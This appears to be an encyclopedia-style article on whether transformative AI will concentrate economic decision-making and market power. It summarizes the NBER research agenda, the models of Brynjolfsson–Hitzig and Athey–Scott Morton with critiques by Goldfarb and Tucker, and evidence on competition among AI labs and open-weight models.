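# Transformative AI and the concentration of economic decision-making and power

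## The question the research agenda asks

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change an economy about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It raises the question of who decides how a society uses its resources. In a market economy, millions of people decide, each about a shop, a farm, a budget or a working day. If AI systems could take in what all those people know and act on it better than they do, far fewer people might make these decisions, and those few might hold a great deal of economic and political power. AI could also spread decision-making more widely, by making expertise cheap enough for a two-person firm to do what once took a corporation.

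In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) list the concentration of economic decision-making and power as one of nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. The other eight are growth, innovation, income distribution, geoeconomics (the use of economic strength as leverage over other countries), information flows, safety, human well-being and the transition to transformative AI. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organization, issued the agenda as Working Paper 34256 in September 2025, and *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, reprinted it in November 2026.

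### What counts as transformative

The agenda defines transformative AI by its effect on total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital in use do not explain. AI is transformative if it makes that productivity grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average, according to the summary Wladawsky-Berger published on his technology blog. If the historical average were 1 percent a year, productivity would double in about 70 years. At 3 percent it would double in 23 years, and at 5 percent in 14.

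This definition describes an outcome without specifying what the AI can do. Brynjolfsson and Korinek have also used other definitions. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft of the agenda that they wrote with Agrawal in November 2024, started from a comparison with the industrial revolution and proposed a set of indicators, none with a sharp boundary. For a later conference, the three instead asked participants to assume a level of capability in which there are millions of AI systems, each at the level of the world's best minds and working many times faster than a person.

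The choice matters for the question of power because a company could have the capability and a commanding position years before measured productivity growth rises, as factories, regulators and customers adjust slowly. The agenda requires productivity growth to at least triple, which has not yet happened. Brynjolfsson puts US productivity growth in 2025 at around 2.7 percent, nearly double the past decade's average of 1.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. His figure also appears to be for labor productivity, which is not the measure the agenda uses.

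### One system, a few, or many

Two of the agenda's 21 numbered questions belong to this challenge. *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画* (himaginary, 2025), a Japanese blog post on the paper, reproduces both. The first is about the risk that AI-driven economic power ends up with a few companies, countries or other entities, and the second is about how AI might shift political power.

Wladawsky-Berger lists more specific questions under these headings. Will a single AI system dominate, or a small number of comparable systems, or many with different strengths? How will transformative AI affect concentration in the rest of the economy? Will large retailers and manufacturers gain an advantage over small shops and plants, or will AI spread expertise so widely that competition flourishes?

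Brynjolfsson and colleagues see two opposed tendencies in the AI industry itself. The success of ever-larger models points toward few firms because of the cost of building them. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites research in which model performance follows a power law in data, compute and the number of parameters, and an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Under a power law, each further step of improvement requires a multiple of the previous inputs. Unless efficiency gains keep pace, the cost of staying at the frontier also multiplies, and fewer companies can afford it.

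The success of open-source models, and of low-cost models that perform nearly as well as the leaders, works against concentration. A customer who can get almost the same performance for a fraction of the price limits what the leader can charge. Both tendencies can hold at once, with a handful of companies at the frontier and many others selling slightly weaker models. The leaders' advantage then depends on how much the extra performance is worth to the buyer. It is worth little for drafting letters, but it may be worth almost anything to a trading firm or an army whose rival has the better model.

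Similar questions arise about the rest of the economy. A large retailer has more sales data than a corner shop and can spread the cost of an AI system over thousands of branches. The corner shop gains forecasting, bookkeeping and legal advice that it could never have afforded to hire people to provide. Which gain is larger is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from trade to trade.

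The 2024 draft included the pair of tendencies and the question about retailers. The questions about manufacturers and about how many AI systems will dominate came later. In the draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked which types of decision would move, a more specific question than whether power in general becomes more or less centralized.

### The calculation debate, reopened

The challenge draws on the socialist calculation debate among economists. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without private ownership of the means of production, genuine market prices for capital goods cannot form, so a central planner cannot allocate those goods efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself.

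*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) challenges the premise "with enough information". Hayek granted that economists had fully worked out the mathematics of the best allocation, in which the rate at which users would trade one good for another is the same in every use. If one factory would give up two tons of coal for a ton of steel and another would give up three, a swap at two and a half leaves both better off. The allocation is optimal only when no such swaps remain. But nobody at the center knows those rates, because they depend on what Hayek called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which truck is running half empty, which warehouse has surplus stock, or which customer will accept a substitute. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning its holder cannot easily write it down or pass it on. Hayek concluded that the people who have this knowledge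 must make the decisions, with prices to coordinate them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economize on it without having to learn why.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add a second obstacle, drawn from Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality. Even if all the local knowledge reached headquarters, no human could process it. They cite an estimate that conscious, deliberate reasoning runs at as low as 60 bits per second.

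AI affects both obstacles. Machine learning extracts know-how from sales records, sensor readings and transcripts, and turns it into data that can be sent elsewhere. Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, with detailed data from the tills, may now know more about a town's taste in ice cream than the local shopkeeper does. A current AI model can also process hundreds of pages or more in a single pass, so one decision process can weigh much more information about a firm at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig build a formal model on these two changes that predicts larger firms and less autonomy for local managers.

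Faster information processing does not necessarily make central planning of a whole economy workable. It answers Hayek's objection more directly than Mises's, because a faster computer does not produce market prices for machine tools in a country where nobody trades them. A company's head office does not have this problem, because it plans inside a market and can use outside prices. The case for centralization is therefore stronger for firms than for nations, and the agenda's questions about retailers and manufacturers are better founded than a proposal to revive national planning boards would be.

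Economists who agree that AI has changed the debate over economic planning draw very different conclusions. Naidu, in *The Evidence-based Policy Path to Socialism*, thinks that better algorithms and transaction-level data have changed the terms of the debate, and moves on from planning to questions of democracy. Acemoglu (2023) still wants decentralization but doubts that markets will produce it on their own, because control of data keeps new competitors out. He proposes turning Hayek's argument "on its head, or at least on its side" and using regulation to keep decisions dispersed.

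In 2021, before the agenda, Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote an essay on AI and centralization. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count it among the policy-oriented precursors to their chapter.

### Three things called concentration

Writers on this subject use "concentration" for at least three things: where decisions are made within firms, how a market's sales are divided among firms, and who holds political power. Evidence about one is often mistaken for evidence about another.

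Mrs. Fields Cookies is a clear example of the first. In the 1980s the company ran an expert system at headquarters that prescribed when each store should mix dough, which varieties to push, and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote co-founder Debbi Fields explaining that the store manager's job was now to carry out the plan rather than make it. Decision rights, meaning the authority to decide how to use an asset, a budget or a person's work, had moved from the stores to headquarters. This could have happened without any change in the company's share of national cookie sales.

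The usual simple measure of the second is the four-firm ratio, the share of a market's sales made by its four largest firms. In an imaginary city, ten chains of the same size own 200 equally busy bakery shops. Each chain has 10 percent of sales, so the four-firm ratio is 40 percent. The table shows some changes to the city.

| Situation | Four-firm ratio | Who decides what a shop bakes |
|---|---|---|
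| Ten equal chains, managers free to choose | 40% | 200 shop managers |
| Same chains, each with a scheduling system at head office | 40% | 10 head offices |
| Four chains grow to 20% of sales each, managers still free to choose | 80% | 200 shop managers |
| 200 independent shops, all following one vendor's AI system | 2% | 1 AI vendor |

In the second row, decisions centralize but the ratio stays the same. In the third, the ratio doubles but no manager loses any authority. The market in the last row is the least concentrated by sales, the usual measure, yet a single company decides what the whole city eats for breakfast. Sales figures from the industries that use AI systems therefore cannot settle the agenda's question about the number of dominant systems.

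The ratio has other limits. It does not show how sales are divided among the top four firms, since shares of 77, 1, 1 and 1 percent also add up to 80. A high ratio does not prove market power either, because the threat of new entrants can hold prices down. The ratio also depends on the area counted as the market. If ten towns each have four independent shops of equal size, the four-firm ratio is 100 percent within each town but 10 percent across all ten. If four chains then each buy one shop in every town, the ratio across the ten towns rises to 100 percent, though every shopper still has the same four shops to choose from. Something similar has happened in the United States. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite work by Smith and Ocampo, who traced most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to retailers' expansion into new areas.

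Political power is harder to measure than sales, and the two can change independently. A government that replaced thousands of officials with AI systems under one minister's control would concentrate power without changing any company's market share. Economic concentration can also spill over into politics, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn. In the 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also worried that a highly centralized system might make better economic decisions but still erode individual autonomy and liberty.

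### What followed the agenda

In the same month as the working paper, the three economists brought colleagues to Stanford for an NBER conference. The resulting book, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), contains sixteen studies. The editors' summaries in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* show that the question is unsettled. Athey and Morton find that AI's high fixed costs, network effects and data advantages naturally tend toward concentration, while Chatterji, Rock and Talamás expect the traditional advantages of large corporations to erode once any startup can get genius-level AI. The contributors assumed that very powerful AI exists, so their results are not evidence that it will arrive. A second collection, volume 2 of *The Digitalist Papers*, came out in December 2025 with 21 essays and all three economists among its editors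 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

On July 13, 2026, the three and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, released a short public statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Within days there were nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories warn of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time, and call for incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI so that it complements humans. The only risk they name is job displacement. They do not mention concentration of power, though Agrawal said in the press release that AI could severely concentrate wealth, depending on how people redesign their political and economic systems.

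John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. His complaint is close to Hayek's, since officials who steer a technology are also central decision-makers who lack the knowledge to do it. Acemoglu, who signed, replied in effect that AI already has a direction. In his view, pursuing artificial general intelligence amounts to an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work.

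Several of the people who framed the question have ties to companies with a stake in the answer. Korinek joined an economic council at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in June 2025, three months before the working paper appeared (UVA Darden, 2025). In March 2026 he joined the company's new research institute while on leave from Virginia (Campus Technology, *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI*, 2026). By the time of the July statement he was its head of Transformative AI Economic Studies (Buie-Moltz, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, 2026).

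Zoë Hitzig, who wrote a paper on Hayek with Brynjolfsson, listed OpenAI as an affiliation on the slides when she presented it in September 2025 (Hitzig and Brynjolfsson, 2025, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*). She later moved to the same institute as Korinek, as Anthropic announced. Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, which helps organizations find and measure the value of AI, and he advises a venture capital firm (Link Ventures, *Erik Brynjolfsson, PhD*). Microsoft helps to fund the NBER initiative behind the conference.

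These ties seem unlikely to slant the agenda in the companies' favor on this point, since the concentration of power in AI companies is an awkward subject for an AI company to raise. They could more plausibly have influenced the premise that transformative AI may be only a few years off, since the companies also tell their investors this. A reader who doubts that timetable may still accept the agenda's questions.

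## Formal models of who decides and who profits

The book that grew out of the agenda contains two models that bear directly on concentration. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask who in a company should hold decision rights once AI can absorb local knowledge. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton ask who keeps the gains when a seller with market power supplies the AI.

### A headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig build on the property rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed between 1986 and 1990. In this theory, contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation, and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. Ownership also affects how much effort people put in, because an owner who falls out with a partner can leave and take the asset along.

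The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafes in a chain. Events run in three steps.

1. The parties agree on who owns the cafes. Either headquarters owns both, or each manager owns her own.
2. Each party invests at its own expense. A manager might learn what the neighborhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this kind of effort in advance.
3. The cafes earn money, and the parties split it.

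The split follows the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing joint earnings. Each party receives the average amount its arrival adds to what the group can earn, across all the orders in which the parties could join one at a time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the two managers cannot team up without headquarters. A manager arrives before headquarters in half of the possible orders, so what she could earn alone has a weight of one half. What she adds when only headquarters is present has a weight of one sixth, and what she adds when both other parties are present has a weight of one third.

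Each party gets only part of what its effort adds, so everyone invests too little. The better arrangement is the one that does more to correct this. Which one that is depends on two numbers:

- The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more an extra unit of investment is worth when headquarters directs both cafes together. It is at least 1, and 1.3 means 30 percent more.
- Local autonomy, α, runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of her investment's value that a manager could still realize without headquarters.

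The full-group term is the same under both arrangements, so it cancels. The rest of a manager's incentive is λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafes and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make investment more than 60 percent more valuable, while if α is zero, any coordination gain is enough.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it is based only on the managers' incentives. Headquarters always invests more when it owns the cafes, so central ownership can also be better below the threshold if headquarters' contribution matters enough.

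### Where local knowledge comes in

Hayek's argument adds the assumption that each cafe is useless without its manager's knowledge, which she cannot hand over. If headquarters owns both cafes but has the cooperation of only one manager, it cannot use the other cafe. Headquarters and one manager therefore produce no coordination gain together, and owning the cafes no longer strengthens headquarters' incentive. The manager's incentive is still stronger when she owns her cafe, because learning local tastes also raises what she could earn on her own. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is.

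AI makes this knowledge transferable. It also adds new knowledge, such as fraud patterns that no person could have found in the transactions. Headquarters can then own the cafe and the knowledge together, and the comparison is again λ > 1 + 3α.

Even after an AI system has learned everything managers know, centralization is not guaranteed. For example, two cafes that share little beyond a logo have a λ close to 1, and their managers may still be the better owners.

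### How much headquarters can process

The last version of the model has N managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their cafes. If the managers are all alike, central ownership wins if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafes and an α of 0.2, the second factor is about 1.24. The threshold is about 2.49 if headquarters can process five cafes, and it falls to about 1.24 if AI raises that capacity, K, to ten. This condition, too, is sufficient but not necessary. With two cafes and full capacity, the threshold reduces to 1 + 3α.

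At full capacity, larger chains have a lower threshold. With α at 0.2, the threshold is 1.6 for two cafes and 1.24 for ten, and approaches 1.2 for very large chains. This fits the prediction that AI favors large firms, although Brynjolfsson and Hitzig simplify by assuming that λ does not depend on how many cafes headquarters coordinates.

Part of the drop from 2.49 to 1.24 comes from an assumption that is stronger in the chapter's equations than in its prose. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say a cafe that headquarters cannot process misses out on the coordination gain, but in their equations the cafe loses all its value in every coalition except the full group. If it kept its ordinary value, the threshold at K = 5 would be about 1.49, and the extra processing power would matter much less.

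### Goldfarb's case for the opposite result

*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's published comment on the chapter, argues that AI could just as well decentralize decisions. Goldfarb was responding to an earlier version of the model, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig presented at the September 2025 workshop. In that version, one headquarters and one "entrepreneur" bargain over an even split. Once knowledge could move, the model had no general result, because the outcome depended on whose investment mattered more. The coordination multiplier in the published version tilts the result toward centralization.

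Goldfarb's main objection still applies after the revision. He points out that in a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already describes the local work. AI could give the franchisee that tacit knowledge, so a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede in section 4.3 of the published chapter that the same logic can favor decentralization if headquarters' own knowledge becomes transferable to managers. They add that the center still has the advantage when λ is high and α is low. But Goldfarb expects AI to change α. A manager who can get headquarters' expertise from an AI system can do more alone, which raises her α and therefore the threshold.

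The table applies this to the ten cafes. The last column drops the locked-door assumption.

| Situation | K | α | Threshold for λ, published formula | Threshold if unprocessed cafes keep their ordinary value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 | 0.2 | 2.49 | 1.49 |
| AI helps only headquarters | 10 | 0.2 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| AI helps headquarters and managers | 10 | 0.8 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

With the published formula, AI that helps both sides still lowers the threshold, from 2.49 to 1.98. With the milder assumption, the same AI raises the threshold from 1.49 to 1.98, making central ownership harder to justify. Whether AI raises or lowers the threshold therefore depends on which assumption is used and on how much AI raises α. Neither side estimates λ or α for any real company.

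Goldfarb also argues that AI equips individuals to do what once took a department. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. Better coordination can also leave ownership spread across many firms. Shopify and Amazon's marketplace provide logistics, payments and analytics to millions of small sellers, who decide what to sell.

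Goldfarb's last argument is that access may spread quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and by late 2024 about 40 percent of US adults under 65 used generative AI. In the chapter, he sees no specific reason why transformative AI would spread less widely, as long as several models compete. These figures measure only use, though, and a cafe owner with a chatbot still lacks the sales data of a thousand other cafes. Goldfarb also warns that dispersal would put tools for cyberattacks, misinformation and advanced weapons into more hands.

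People who expect AI to centralize economic decision-making and people who expect the opposite both cite Sam Altman's prediction of one-person, billion-dollar companies as support. Each such company would be fully centralized, since one person would decide everything, but an economy with thousands of them could still be more dispersed than today's.

### The authors' own list of limits

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep decisions local. One is that machine learning works best on common patterns with plenty of data, and less well in rare situations. Radiologists, for instance, still have an edge on unusual cases. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that this argument contradicts the book's premise of very powerful AI. Their reply is fair within the thought experiment, but it is little help with questions about the next few years.

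Communication delay also limits centralization. A rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth, and a trading program or a military drone may have only milliseconds to act, though a cafe can wait a second for its head office. The paper accepts this limit but argues that the economy could still be far more centralized than it is now.

In their workshop slides, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also considered whether AI might empower the periphery as much as the center. They answered "Maybe" and cited evidence that single AI agents beat complex setups of several agents. This is a weak reply to Goldfarb, because comparing one agent with several on a task reveals little about whether a restaurant owner who has AI still needs a franchise.

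Law can also keep decisions dispersed, through merger control, limits on pooling data, or licensing rules that require a human doctor or pilot. People may simply want a human judge. The paper treats these as political constraints on an economic tendency toward centralization. It also predicts that local decision-making will do well in turbulent periods, so centralization might not rise steadily during the transition.

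### What the model leaves out

The model represents AI only as a change in which knowledge can be transferred and how much headquarters can process. Nobody owns the AI, and no supplier charges for it, withdraws it, or learns from the data that passes through it. In practice, a cafe chain would probably rent its AI from another company, which could take much of the chain's gains from coordination.

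The parties also choose the owner together to make the total as large as possible. The result therefore shows which arrangement is efficient, but a powerful headquarters might impose central ownership even where it is inefficient. The model has no rival chains, so the chapter's prediction of greater industry concentration is plausible but goes beyond the equations. Goldfarb similarly objects to drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of one firm.

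### When one seller supplies the AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a small country that imports AI from a foreign company with market power. The import assumption matters because the supplier's profit leaves the country, so nobody there can spend it. They suggest that the model also roughly fits a country with its own AI companies if few of its people receive the profits.

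The country has two sectors, and neither exports. In one, many firms sell differentiated products and can adopt AI. Adoption is all or nothing, and a firm that adopts no longer needs unskilled workers. Those workers crowd into the other sector, which might be care or cleaning, and push down wages there.

The supplier can charge a usage fee on each unit a firm produces, which raises the firm's cost per unit, or a fixed access fee per firm. Firms also pay a domestic license fee, which goes back to households, so each firm has to earn enough to cover both the access fee and the license fee. If these two fees are equal and total spending stays the same, only half as many firms can survive. Consumers then have less variety, and the industry becomes more concentrated.

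What limits the fees is that a firm can always go back to the old method and pay neither. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest combinations of fees that firms will still accept the adoption frontier:

p ≤ m × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s

Here p is the usage fee, φ the access fee, and F the license fee. A unit costs m to make under the old method, and s is the cost of the skilled labor that a unit still needs with AI. The parameter σ measures how readily consumers switch between products.

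Wages enter the model through m. When a firm's rivals adopt AI and lay off their unskilled workers, those workers become cheaper to hire, which makes the old method more attractive to the firm. Without open AI models or competing suppliers, the main thing holding down the price of AI is the low pay of the workers it has displaced.

### Why capping one fee is not enough

In a made-up example of the trade-off, the old method costs $10 a unit, AI still needs $4 of skilled labor, σ is 3, and wages and total spending stay fixed. All three rows lie on the frontier. The effective price is the price consumers pay, with the loss of variety counted as a price increase.

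| Usage fee per unit | Access fee, as a multiple of the license fee | Unit cost | Number of firms | Effective price (index) | Supplier's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 0 | $10 | 100 | 100 | 40% |
| $3 | 1.04 | $7 | 49 | 100 | 46% |
| $1 | 3 | $5 | 25 | 100 | 38% |

A supplier that is free to choose ends up close to the middle row. If a regulator then caps the usage fee at $1, the supplier roughly triples its access fee and loses only about a sixth of its revenue. About half of the remaining firms close. Unit costs fall, but the loss of variety cancels the benefit, so the effective price does not change. If the regulator bans access fees instead, the supplier moves to the top row and consumers again gain nothing.

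In the textbook case the number of firms is fixed, so a seller can keep usage fees low and collect its profit through access fees without distorting anything. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, access fees drive firms out. They conclude that regulating one fee alone does not guarantee an improvement for the country, and that a regulator has to constrain both. Regulating one fee may still help, since in the example the supplier's share falls and the difference goes to skilled labor.

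### When displaced workers lose

In standard trade models, workers who lose from a new technology gain if its price later rises, because firms hire some of them back. Athey and Scott Morton identify conditions for a "double harm", in which displaced workers lose when cheap AI arrives and lose again when its price rises.

All-or-nothing adoption is one way this can happen. As long as the fees stay below the frontier, raising them brings back no jobs for unskilled workers, but it makes products more expensive and reduces their variety. Skilled workers also move into the other sector, and the effect on unskilled workers depends on the work there. If the two groups can easily replace each other, both lose in real terms. If the work needs them in fixed proportions, as a surgeon needs a nurse, unskilled workers can earn more and may even gain in real terms.

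The double harm can also arise when a country trades both goods at world prices. The appendix gives an example with three production methods. As AI gets cheaper, firms switch from a method that relies on unskilled labor to one that relies on skilled labor, and finally to one that uses a lot of AI and few workers, most of them unskilled. Unskilled wages fall mostly in the middle stage. Once firms reach the last stage, a higher AI price shrinks the industry and hurts the unskilled workers who remain.

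Workers do better if the price of AI falls along with the cost of providing it, and if other sectors can make good use of the workers who move into them. Athey and Scott Morton therefore pair competition policy with training and with public spending on teaching, nursing and care.

The paper assumes that the supplier has market power, so its model cannot show that AI will end up in few hands. The paper acknowledges that open models and fast followers might keep prices down, and that cutting profits too far could weaken the incentive to develop better AI. It also warns that a country may forget how to produce without AI, which would raise m in the frontier. If the old method came to cost $12 instead of $10, the highest usage fee without an access fee would rise from $6 to $8. The supplier might also fall under the control of a hostile government, which could care more about weakening the country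 than about profit.

### Tucker on how AI companies earn their money

Catherine Tucker, an MIT economist who wrote the published comment on the chapter, thinks the harm depends on how AI companies charge. In *Monetizing AI* (2025), a Technology Policy Institute podcast episode, she recalls that people in the late 1990s expected Microsoft to charge companies like Disney heavily for a place in its browser's menu of "channels". The menu soon disappeared, and advertising paid for much of the internet. If advertising pays for AI too, there may be no subscription price for a monopolist to raise, and the harm depends largely on how much people dislike ads. She adds that entering the AI market has been much easier than people predicted two years earlier.

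Tucker's third possibility, after subscriptions and advertising, is that firms buy most AI services. In that case, she says, the outcome depends on how competitive both the AI suppliers and their customers are. Athey and Scott Morton model this case, so her objection weakens fears about consumer subscriptions more than it weakens the results of their model. She also sees many AI companies simply charging a usage fee per query to cover their costs.

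Advertising would not remove the supplier's power either, since a company that recommends products can steer buyers to its own. Tucker is skeptical, citing research that found little effect when Google launched its own services in search, because hardly anyone clicked on them. But a search page also shows rival links underneath, which an AI assistant that gives a single answer may leave out.

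## Measurements of concentration among AI labs and in the wider economy

Athey and Scott Morton assume that the seller of AI has market power. Whether any seller will have such power depends largely on the AI industry's costs, which Korinek and Vipra analyze in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024).

### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Much of the expense of an AI model comes before the first sale. The computing for pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, cost an estimated $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Adapting the pre-trained model to one kind of work, such as handling medical records, costs much less. Running a model is cheap. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) from GPT-4o, which was probably close to what they cost OpenAI to produce.

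This cost structure creates economies of scale. If a lab spends $1 billion to create a model and $1 to run each unit of service, its average cost is $3 per unit when it sells half a billion units and $1.20 when it sells five billion. A lab selling five billion units could charge $1.50 and make a profit, while a rival selling half a billion units of an equally good model would lose $1.50 per unit at that price. The same model can also check code and plan holidays, so the lab can spread its $1 billion over many industries.

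The number of AI labs that can survive depends on whether the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than customers' payments. Suppose customers pay labs $10 billion a year beyond running costs, and each lab needs $1 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support ten labs. If the frontier cost triples every year and payments only double, after three years each lab needs $27 billion and the labs have $80 billion to share, enough for two. If payments quadruple every year instead, they have $640 billion, enough for 23. These numbers are upper limits, because labs that compete cut their prices, which leaves less to share.

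Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether the AI market or spending on compute would grow faster. The journal version of their paper, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), lists natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, among the possible outcomes. Both the market and compute spending have since grown sharply. The generative AI market was worth an estimated $3 billion in 2023. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, notes that Anthropic alone was reportedly approaching $45 billion in annualized revenue by May 2026. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

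### Compute, data and talent

Compute matters partly because it helps a lab get the other two inputs, researchers and data. Researchers prefer employers with enough chips for ambitious experiments, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them. Good public text is running short, and 79 percent of US news sites in one survey blocked OpenAI's web crawler. Google, Meta and xAI can draw on data from their own platforms. A lab without a platform can generate synthetic training data, but this takes compute.

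However, the final training run may be a smaller barrier than outsiders assumed. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Anthropic's entire compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was reportedly on track to reach $6 billion.

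A rival could raise $140 million for a training run and still not know how to design it. Labs also spend money on experiments, other research and serving customers. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, though he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Unlike a data center, know-how can leave a company with an employee, but labs have published much less about their methods since ChatGPT appeared.

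Some of the know-how for training models efficiently is public, and labs that are behind can download it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text datasets from the same years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and the best private data may differ greatly from public data.

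### What could tip the market to one firm

Korinek and Vipra fear that the AI market will repeat the history of digital platforms. Many platform companies entered, lost money for years and then failed or were acquired, leaving one or a few to collect monopoly profits. Economies of scale and network effects helped the survivors. Network effects are weaker in AI, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins.

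People tend to stay with the assistant they know, which also protects a market leader. Anthropic still raised its annualized revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, amid strong demand for AI that writes code and carries out tasks. Some of this growth probably came from new demand rather than from customers leaving OpenAI, so it is weak evidence about how readily existing users switch.

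Data feedback could be more powerful. Users' conversations become training data, which improves the model and attracts more users. But the economist Joshua Gans, in *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, points out that a newcomer can use the same loop to catch up once people start using its system. Korinek and Vipra also cite his finding that feedback can favor the firm that is behind if the returns to additional data fall quickly enough.

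Suppose a lab must quadruple its data to halve its error rate. The leader has four times the follower's data, so its error rate is 10 percent when the follower's is 20 percent. If both quadruple their data, the rates fall to 5 and 10 percent. The leader's advantage shrinks from ten percentage points to five, even though it collected four times as much new data as the follower.

Newer training methods may make user data more valuable. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects newsletter, 2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead of open-weight developers by applying reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) directly to user feedback. A lab would then need people to use its own service, because a developer whose model runs on other companies' computers may never receive the feedback.

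A good AI model also helps build the next one, a source of increasing returns that search engines and social networks lacked. A lab with better internal models than its rivals can do research faster and may extend its lead, as long as further progress does not become too difficult too quickly.

There are signs of such a speed-up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text from its own code. The models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The evidence for such estimates is hard to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration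 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

A speed-up tips the market towards the leading lab only if that lab accelerates more than its rivals, and at least two labs appear to be accelerating together. Rivals can also pay to use the leader's public models in their own research, so a runaway lead would most likely come from models the leader does not release.

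### From one leader to several

At the end of 2023, the generative AI market looked close to tipping. OpenAI had 39 percent of spending, and Microsoft, which sold services based on OpenAI's models, had 30 percent. Google DeepMind, the next largest, had 7 percent.

By November 2024, sixteen labs had produced models better than the original GPT-4, although that model dated from March 2023 and beating it no longer put a lab at the frontier. On a popular leaderboard where people compared anonymous answers, the top model had only a 57.7 percent chance of beating the fourth-ranked one. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in under 20 months. It still led in users and revenue, however, and some smaller labs were already giving up their independence. Microsoft, for example, had hired most of Inflection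 AI's staff.

The field has since split roughly into providers of closed models, of which Interconnects counts four substantive ones, and a much larger group of open-weight developers, though adoption is highly concentrated in a few of these developers. Open models provide less competition the further they lag behind closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long several major open-weight releases lagged behind closed models. For each, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

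| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These lags show no steady trend. They grow by a day for each day that no better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind by December 3, 2026.

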